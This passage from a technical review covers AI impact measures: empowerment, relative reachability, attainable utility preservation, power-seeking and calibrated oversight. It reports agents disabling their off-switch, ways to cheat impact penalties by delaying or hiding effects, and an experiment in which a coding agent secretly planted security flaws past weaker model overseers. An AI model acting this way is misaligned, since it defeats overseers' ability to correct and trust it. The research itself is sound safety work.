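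They also consider undetectability as a measure of impact. An ideal observer receives a growing random sample of all the data about the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever switched on. The measure is the share of the data the observer needs before the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. A larger share means a smaller impact, so a penalty would have to decrease as the share grows.

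This use of information escapes the one-bit limit. If the AI has blacked out a million houses, and blackouts are otherwise rare, a record from any one of them is enough to detect the effect. If it has blacked out one house, someone checking a million records at random would have to go through half a million on average before finding it. But one death would also be hard to find among a million records, so it would count as a small impact. The measure might also encourage the AI to destroy evidence.

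Any of these penalties requires someone to set μ. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They don't consider this especially safe, because a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may not even be a safe value in between. If people can see that the AI has acted, their reaction could affect economic policy or the development of later AIs, and the AI may be able to predict this.

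### Experiments, and the opposite use

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an agent learns to reduce its own empowerment or CMI to avoid side effects. Amodei and colleagues left better versions of the penalty to future work, and most later papers on side effects mention empowerment only to explain why they use something else.

The closest experiment is by Guckelsberger and colleagues, whose hostile game character reduced the player's empowerment rather than its own. The weight on the player's empowerment was between −1 and 0, but the weight on the character's own was between 0 and 1, so the character was never penalized for having influence. When they lowered the weight on its own empowerment, the character stopped healing the player in the lava and let the player die. A designer who wants a harmless agent has to be careful about whose influence the penalty reduces.

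Measuring influence without penalizing it avoids some of these difficulties. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes evaluating language model agents by their empowerment, partly because this might reveal growing capabilities that task-specific tests miss. The paper warns that optimizing for empowerment can encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely, and recommends using it alongside explicit safety checks.

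Roboticists who use empowerment for safety usually try to increase it. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, argue that an agent with many possible futures is safer because it can still act to prevent the bad ones. They tested this in a simulated box divided by a wall with two tunnels through it. The narrow tunnel was closer to the goal, but an agent halfway through it could not get out within five steps and often bumped into the sides, so its empowerment there was low. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal plus a bonus for empowerment. As the bonus increased, the agent came to prefer the wider tunnel, even though that route took longer.

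Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, applied the idea to a simulated drone. To keep its empowerment finite without adding noise, they use the logarithm of the volume of space that it can reach within a short time without a collision. A drone flying fast towards a wall has less of this space than one hovering in the same place, because many of its possible paths end in the wall. The reward at each moment is

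r(x) = r_d(x) log(c V(x)),

where r_d rewards being near the target, V is the reachable volume and c is a constant. The reward becomes negative when V falls below 1/c, so a smaller c makes the drone more cautious.

On 100 maps with obstacles in different positions, the most cautious version succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 82% for a drone with only the ordinary reward. It took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.56 seconds for the ordinary drone. A slightly less cautious version succeeded 92% of the time and spent 73% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the ordinary drone. Daubt and Redder did not compare their method with other safety methods or test it on a real drone.

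*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes an explicit penalty for moving into states with low empowerment, to keep robots out of situations they probably could not recover from. It covers a pendulum and a robot arm that has to avoid forbidden zones, but gives only expected results.

These methods aim to protect the robot rather than its surroundings. Empowerment over the whole state might lead a robot to keep a vase intact, since an intact vase offers more options than a broken one. But *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that it would also encourage the robot to interfere with changes it did not cause, for example by stopping a diner from eating the sushi. Daubt and Redder's measure does not even protect the vase, because it counts only the positions that the drone can reach. A drone sturdy enough to fly through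 a vase undamaged would have no reason to go around it, and clearing the vase out of the way would not reduce the number of positions it could reach.

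## Impact measures that compare outcomes with a baseline

To spare the vase and still let the diner eat the sushi, a penalty has to separate the changes an agent makes from those that would have happened anyway. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, who introduced relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of such a penalty into two choices. The baseline is the state or course of events with which one compares what the agent brings about. The deviation measures how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

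r(s, a) − β d(s′; b),

where s′ is the state it has reached, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β sets the size of the penalty.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions. A ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the agent will still break eggs to earn the reward for the omelette, but it won't break a vase just to save a few seconds of walking.

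### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works well if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can never be reached again, and the agent is penalized for this. The agent therefore takes the sushi off the belt on its way to its goal. Preventing a change that the agent would not have caused, in order to avoid a penalty, is called interference.

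The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to step in. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another of the grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects its reward, and puts it back on the belt to break. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting.

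*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The penalty for rescuing the vase applies once, when the agent earns the reward, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

The table shows how relative reachability, with later states discounted, performed with each baseline in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues. In the third test, the agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it into a corner.

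| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

However, comparing one step at a time misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. A model predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing more, starting from both its current state and the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two predicted futures.

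Rollouts also have a flaw, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an example. An agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty and leaving it open doesn't add to it. Closing the door is a kind of offsetting that people want, so the paper recommends running the baseline from the beginning instead.

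*All's Well That Ends Well* proposes penalties based on a distance between states and proves that their total depends only on the agent's final impact. Closing the door in time would therefore cancel the penalty for opening it. But if rescuing the vase counted as an impact, the agent could also cancel that penalty by undoing the rescue.

### Measuring the deviation

One measure of deviation is unreachability, or how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In the box test, pushing the box in any direction is irreversible, since the agent ends up on the other side of it. Every push therefore gets the same penalty, and the agent takes the shortest route, which puts the box in the corner. Unreachability fails this test with all three baselines.

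Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might want to get to. Let R(x; y) be the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. The deviation is

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0 ),

the average loss of reachability over all |S| states. States that have become easier to reach do not count.

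Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under function i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty and the resulting reward are

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait) |

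R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, wait).

Dividing by the total keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the lamp robot stands at the button with the lamp off, and can also smash the lamp, so the lamp can be off, on or smashed. The discount is 0.99, and AUP uses two auxiliary goals. One gives a reward of 1 for each step the lamp is on, and the other gives 1 for each step it is off but intact. As before, the lamp figures in this section are calculated from the invented example. A press is easy to undo, since the reachability of "off" from "on" is 0.989, but the robot cannot undo smashing the lamp.

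| Deviation from waiting | Press | Smash |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0.010 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.003 | 0.663 |
| AUP penalty, after scaling | 0.010 | 0.995 |

All three penalize smashing far more than pressing, which none of the information measures did. But relative reachability is less sensitive to the extent of the damage than it looks. If the robot could operate a million such lamps, smashing one would put two thirds of all possible states out of reach, since that lamp could no longer be on or off. Smashing two would remove eight ninths. Without discounting, the penalty is therefore 0.667 for smashing one lamp and nearly 1 for smashing all million. AUP does better if its designer includes an auxiliary goal of having as many lamps lit as possible, because a single lamp then accounts for only a millionth of that goal's value.

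### Leaving room for future tasks

The 2020 paper derives a similar measure from one reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that breaks the vase cannot later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward during its present task for its ability to complete a randomly drawn future task. Each future task is to reach some goal state, and its value is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need.

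On its own, this reward invites interference. With γ = 0.99, an agent that could fetch the sushi in five steps would value that future task at 0.951, and it gets nothing for the task if the diner eats the sushi first. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both set off for the goal, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it:

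value of task i = average of γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′),

where Nᵢ′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If the sushi has gone in the reference agent's world, the task is worth nothing whatever the real agent does. If the vase is still intact there, breaking it costs the real agent the full value of every task that needs it.

By definition, an auxiliary reward gives an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, some policy would earn more of it than the baseline policy. This method's auxiliary reward gives no such incentive in a deterministic world, because the larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, and it equals N′ for an agent that follows the baseline policy. In such a world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. These results may not hold when outcomes depend on chance, because two agents with the same policy can end up in different states.

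In grid worlds, rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state failed to prevent side effects when the task required an irreversible action. The future-task reward led to interference when it was used without a reference agent, but adding one led the agent to avoid both side effects and interference.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five small grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They also varied AUP's design choices one at a time.

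| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | None |
| AUP without rollouts | Off-switch |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

The off-switch test shows why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would miss this increase. The test also shows why rollouts matter, since they allow disabling the switch to be compared with actually being shut down. At the discount factor used in the test, that difference in the value of staying on is 250, but it is only 1 if the agent could still disable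 the switch one step later.

The auxiliary goals in these tests were random and made no reference to crates or people, yet five of them were enough. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent's ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with its ability to achieve others. Otherwise, one would have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "avoid side effects". They also expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the stepwise baseline and counts gains, so the table is mostly evidence for those two choices rather than for auxiliary goals as such.

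These worlds were tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so disturbing one cell can destroy a whole pattern. The paper noted that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible at that size.

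In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single random auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, with a modest amount of extra computation. The researchers were surprised that one random goal was enough.

### Which futures, not how many

Empowerment and relative reachability both depend on what an agent can still bring about, but maximizing empowerment gives the agent an incentive to interfere, as in the example of the diner's sushi. Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to define an empowerment-based measure without this incentive.

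Penalizing a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline can miss side effects, such as the swap of the sushi for the vase. Suppose that the agent could reach eight states without the swap, and that the swap makes four of them unreachable and four others reachable. In a deterministic world, empowerment is 3 bits with or without the swap. Relative reachability penalizes only the four losses, so if there are twelve states in all, the penalty is 4/12, or 0.33.

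Turner reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. His 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. It says impact is not about objects or particles, and "isn't quite" about reachable states or empowerment either. An agent can use up means that other goals would need, as when it turns the planet into paperclips, or it can acquire means that serve almost any goal. Painting one car pink has little impact because it does little of either. Turner proves that, among all computable goals, an agent cannot change its ability to achieve one without changing its ability to achieve another, so it cannot avoid the penalty entirely.

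The essay does not say exactly where empowerment goes wrong, but a later paper does. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as its average attainable value over many possible reward functions R:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ],

where V_R(s) is the most reward it could collect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

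If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can choose among n states has power n/(n + 1).

| States the agent can settle in after one step | Power | Empowerment (bits) |
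|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 |

Empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent can tell apart and select, while power measures how good the best of them is likely to be. Going from 2 options to 100 multiplies empowerment by more than six but raises power by only half, because an agent that already has several options gains little power from one more.

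Empowerment and power can also rank states differently. Suppose an agent goes through one of two rooms and then settles in one of two gardens. In one building each room leads to a different garden, while in a second building both rooms lead to both gardens. One-step and two-step empowerment are 1 bit in both buildings, although in the second the agent can choose its room and its garden separately. With random rewards and a discount of 1/2, power is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. This example is modelled on one that Turner and colleagues use against empowerment. They concede that measuring the capacity from actions to the agent's whole path could fix the problem, and here that would give 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second.

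Power depends on the chosen distribution of rewards. If the only reward considered is for being in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. The definition also assumes that the agent acts perfectly. Anyone can therefore win the lottery under this definition, since some policy picks the winning ticket. To correct this, Turner and colleagues define a variant that uses only policies the agent knows. Empowerment would need the same correction, because it includes the effects of a button even if the robot has never discovered what the button does.

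### Objections and replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) collects the main difficulties with these measures. One is that doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. If a car's driving system does nothing on a motorway, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to work out such a policy for each task.

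Another difficulty is that small causes can have large effects. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air, which eventually changes the weather. A penalty that compares one actual course of events with one imagined course is therefore large for every action. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences well, because it can foresee these differences. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent does nothing, but a low weight no longer prevents real harm.

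Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. Most of the weather's variation does not come from the robot, so the probability of rain next month is nearly the same whether or not the robot crosses the room. They propose using a divergence between the two distributions, which would bring the baseline approach back to information theory. The choice of divergence matters. For the lamp, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of pressing from waiting was infinite and the total variation distance was 0.9. If the lamp also flipped by itself one time in a hundred when the robot waited, the Kullback-Leibler divergence would be 5.5 bits, and at one time in a million it would be 17.5 bits. The total variation distance would stay close to 0.9, which seems right, since the press has about the same effect in each case.

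The objection from values is harder to answer. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty corrects this. Turner counts it as a strength of AUP that it needs no judgement about which effects are bad. But he also recommends giving present-day agents auxiliary goals related to their surroundings, such as cleaning and stacking pallets for a factory robot. AUP could handle the chemical plant if its auxiliary goals included clean air, but choosing that goal would depend on the designer's values.

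Side effects can also be good. If the plant's AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it should use it, but a penalty on all change would discourage this. Counting only losses would discourage improvements less but would have the off-switch problem, a trade-off that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could treat a high penalty as a reason to ask its designer what to do. That would help with both good and bad effects, if the designer has time to answer.

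Rollouts usually assume that the agent takes one action and then does nothing. An agent that plans to jump must therefore count the consequences of jumping without preparing to land, even if it intends to prepare. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the rollout follow the agent's actual policy instead. An agent that relied on later actions to clean up its effects would then need to be sure that it could take them.

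The remaining choice is the size of the penalty, which is set by λ. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task, because finishing ends the episode and the agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. They suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that a single reduction could take the agent straight from inaction to harm. Turner's essay instead proposes using the impact of a small device that makes one paperclip as a unit. The agent would get a budget of a few such units, which people could raise slowly.

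Even a well-chosen budget can fail if the agent can cheat the impact measure. The essay lists several ways to do this, such as delaying an effect until after the period the penalty covers, or hiding it so that people do not react. It proposes penalizing any action that does not directly help with the task, but does not prove that this would prevent all cheating.

### Controlling one thing and leaving the rest alone

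An agent does not have to choose between seeking influence and avoiding it, if it can treat different parts of the world differently. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, train agents to learn skills, each with one or more target variables, such as whether the agent has picked up a particular tool. The reward for a skill is

reward = Σ (control over each target variable) − (change in all the other variables).

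For two of the three adapted methods, control is the variational estimate of mutual information used in other skill-learning methods, except that the network receives only the target variable as input. The penalty is a weighted distance between the values of the other variables at the start and end of the skill, so the baseline is the starting state.

An earlier method, DUSDi, used mutual information for both parts. It penalized the information that a skill carries about the variables it is not meant to affect. Colaço Carr and colleagues object that this only makes the side effects of different skills the same. If every skill of a robot arm knocks over a nearby cup of coffee, the state of the cup carries no information about which skill the arm used, so the penalty is zero. If the arm has two equally common skills and only one knocks over the cup, the penalty is 1 bit. The arm could then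 lower its penalty to zero by knocking over the cup with both skills, just as the robot that always presses its button has a CMI of zero.

The comparison used three grid worlds. In one, the agent has to collect resources without trampling plants. In another, it has to wade through mud to reach a treasure and then track as little mud as possible across the floor. Only agents with focused skills managed the mud task. When the reward left out the plants and the mud, these agents still mostly avoided the damage, while the others earned the stated reward but did worse on the true one. In the third world, which has four rooms, focused skills covered three to five times as many states as the other methods for the same number of skills used, except for DUSDi, which did about as well. Avoiding side effects therefore did not make the agents worse explorers.

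Like CAI, the method requires someone to divide the world into variables beforehand. Its baseline causes no problems in these grids because only the agent changes anything. If a diner were in the room, a skill for fetching a tool might also include keeping the diner from eating the sushi.

### Tuning the penalty to a target

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, return to the problem of choosing λ. They keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score, such as smaller language models. For each action a they calculate

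Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The system then takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own rating. This avoids having to compute how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which is impractical for a language model.

After each action, someone observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system updates λ:

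λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to make up for a harmful one.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Above some value λ_max, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the system always takes the baseline action, which by assumption does no harm. λ can therefore never rise above λ_max + η. But λ rises with every loss, so if it has a ceiling, the losses do too. After T actions,

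average loss ≤ α + ( (λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T,

where λ₀ is the initial value. The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each bug, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The least thorough fix was the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

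| Tolerated rate of flawed fixes | Actual rate | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, but at a 5% target the system solved only slightly more bugs than the baseline and about half as many as the agent without oversight. In a text adventure with ethical choices, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the score stayed about the same.

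The guarantee depends on someone noticing each harmful action, though Overman and Bayati show that it weakens only gradually if the reports are noisy or late. It also requires the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they cannot tell a harmful action from the baseline, Δ is zero and no value of λ will deter the agent from taking it. The method also controls only an average, and Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after the harm has happened. In the example of the button that blacks out a million houses, λ would rise only after the first blackout.

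## Protecting human influence instead of limiting the agent's

One can also describe a blackout by its effect on the people in the houses. Someone at a light switch has 1 bit of influence over the light before the blackout and none during it. This suggests that a cautious AI could track how much people can affect, and preserve or increase that, instead of limiting its own influence. If it adds up the losses person by person, blacking out a million single-person houses counts as a loss of a million bits. The designer doesn't have to decide whether to list the power grid, the houses or the light bulbs as entities, because people are already separate individuals.

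### Assistance without knowing the goal

In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed three heuristics based on empowerment to replace Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. One heuristic, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount, is to keep the human's empowerment high. A robot can apply it without language, whereas Asimov's rules require the robot to understand words such as "harm". For example, breaking someone's leg or locking them in a room lowers their empowerment.

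The same idea helps assistants, which often have to guess what a person wants and may guess wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a measure of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. In one illustration, a robot that doesn't know where a person is going works out that opening two particular doors would increase the person's empowerment. Calculating empowerment took too long, so they used a faster substitute based on how varied the person's reachable final states are. They tested the method with real users, which they believe nobody had done successfully before. The method could not outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal, so it is mainly useful when the goal is hard to infer.

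In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used effective empowerment, the information that the person's own behaviour transmits to later states. This directs help towards the states the person is trying to reach rather than those they merely could reach. Their assistants helped people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, and in harder versions of an obstacle grid from *AvE*.

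### What happens to bystanders

Raising one person's influence can lower another's. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager gives the manager more choice and everyone else less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment and define it as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(actual assistant),

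where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The reference is an assistant that acts at random.

To estimate empowerment in a given state, their program tries each of the bystander's possible first actions many times and lets everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step run. It calculates how many bits of information the first action gives about the bystander's final position. Because all first actions are equally likely, this is close to the bystander's CAI over its own position. The estimate ignores any control the bystander has over other things, such as boxes.

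Each environment is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. Yang and colleagues trained assistants with four sets of abilities on 100 random layouts each. One type of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

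| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is statistically significant in the last two rows. Both types of assistant had the same layouts, so the difference comes from their objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the other assistant has less reason to freeze the bystander.

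Some losses were less direct. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed it because the user's goals never appeared in that corner.

The corner case shows how much the rates depend on the reference. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so leaving it in place counts as a loss, which it would not if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. The rates therefore combine harm with failure to help. In the last row, the choice of reference may have the opposite effect, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander presumably does so now and then, which lowers the standard for the trained assistants.

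Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts in which agents had to fetch a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. To use this objective, the assistant must know what every bystander can do, and someone has to decide how much each person's influence should count. An unweighted sum lets the assistant reduce one person's empowerment from one bit to zero if someone else gains two bits.

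### Four quantities and how they are ordered

Even with only one person to consider, more bits may not mean more of what that person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how the two are related. In their model, a person has one of N possible goals, which the robot does not know, and pursues it for T steps. G is the goal and ξ is the path of states that results. They compare four quantities:

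- Goal attainment: C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it. The person's individual power is I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where the sum covers all the goals and ζ is at least 1. Someone who is certain to reach any of k goals, and none of the others, has log₂ k bits.
- Goal revelation: I(G; ξ | s) is how much an observer who saw only the path would learn about which goal the person had.
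- Directed information: I(A → ξ | s) is the influence on the path that the person's actual behaviour generates, averaged over their possible goals.
- Empowerment: E(s) is the closed-loop version, the most directed information that any behaviour could generate.

If the goals are equally likely and no path satisfies two of them, then

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s),

where B(s) is a number calculated from individual power. The proof is easiest to follow from right to left.

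Empowerment is at least as large as the directed information because the person's actual behaviour is one of those included in the maximum.

The directed information is at least as large as revelation because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. It splits into two parts:

I(A → ξ | s) = I(G; ξ | s) + I(A → ξ | G, s)

The last term is influence that the goal does not explain, such as the effect of random experimenting. It cannot be negative, and it is zero for someone whose goal fully determines how they respond to each situation. Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable here because it would also count people's reactions to what they see, as it did for the robot with the dead button and the flickering lamp.

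For the lower bound on revelation, imagine an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so its error rate is at most P = 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how uncertain someone can be if their guesses are usually right. It gives

B = log₂ N − h(P) − P log₂(N − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. If P is no better than the error rate of random guessing, B is zero.

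Suppose a person takes the robot's place at the lamp's button. The lamp is off, and the person is equally likely to want it on or off at the next step. They press if they want it on and wait if they want it off, so they succeed with probability 0.9 or 1. With ζ = 1, their individual power is log₂ 1.9 = 0.926 bits and P is 0.05. The four quantities in the chain are then 0.714, 0.758, 0.758 and 0.763 bits. (The lamp figures in this section, and the other figures for which no source is named, are calculations on invented or adapted examples.)

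### Useless switches and a swapped interface

At the lamp the four numbers nearly coincide, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases where they come apart completely.

In one of them, a person stands in a hall with four doors, and each of the person's possible goals is to be in one of the rooms behind the doors. The hall also has a board of seven switches unrelated to any of these goals. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both, and the person has three steps.

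If the switches work, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step, which gives eight options, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits over three steps. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three moments, or never enter, which gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore turns on the switches, and the person cannot reach any goal. Revelation is 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the doors. Adding switches or steps increases the difference in empowerment without limit.

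Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also apply this objection to the earlier assistance methods. It clearly applies to those that count reachable states, like *AvE*. Effective empowerment seems less vulnerable if one calculates it from the person's actual behavior. Someone who only tries the doors transmits no information through the switches, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the doors.

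In the other case, effective empowerment and revelation fail too. A person has two goals, and an interface delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Revelation is 0.9 bits and B is 0.531 bits. Someone then rewires the interface so that each choice delivers what the other used to. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out the goal just as well, so revelation remains 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Any measure that stays the same when the goals swap labels also fails to detect this change.

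This assumes that the person keeps using the interface as before. Someone who noticed the swap could choose the opposite option and again succeed 90% of the time. The example is therefore most worrying when people cannot easily test the interface or when they make a choice only once. For instance, a patient who ticks the wrong box on a consent form because the labels are reversed may not be able to choose again.

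### How often the measures disagree

To see what happens without such special constructions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations, with 50 states in each of 1,000 environments. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was also a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and B 0.274 bits.

The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments. Revelation and B agreed on the best state in 41.8%. Agreement would occur by chance in 2%, so the measures are clearly related, and a state that was best by one measure usually scored well on the others. Agreement declined as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation's design also makes agreement more likely, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, because it includes no useless switches or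 swapped labels.

Noise accounted for most of what the observer could not learn about the goal. The observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty, of which 1.69 bits remained because different behaviours could lead to the same outcome and another 0.14 bits because two goals sometimes called for the same action. If a hundred goals led to only two kinds of behaviour, no observer could learn more than 1 bit about the goal.

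B depends on what would happen if the person pursued goals they may not have, which no record can show. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on revelation:

I(G; ξ | s) ≥ D( p ‖ q ),

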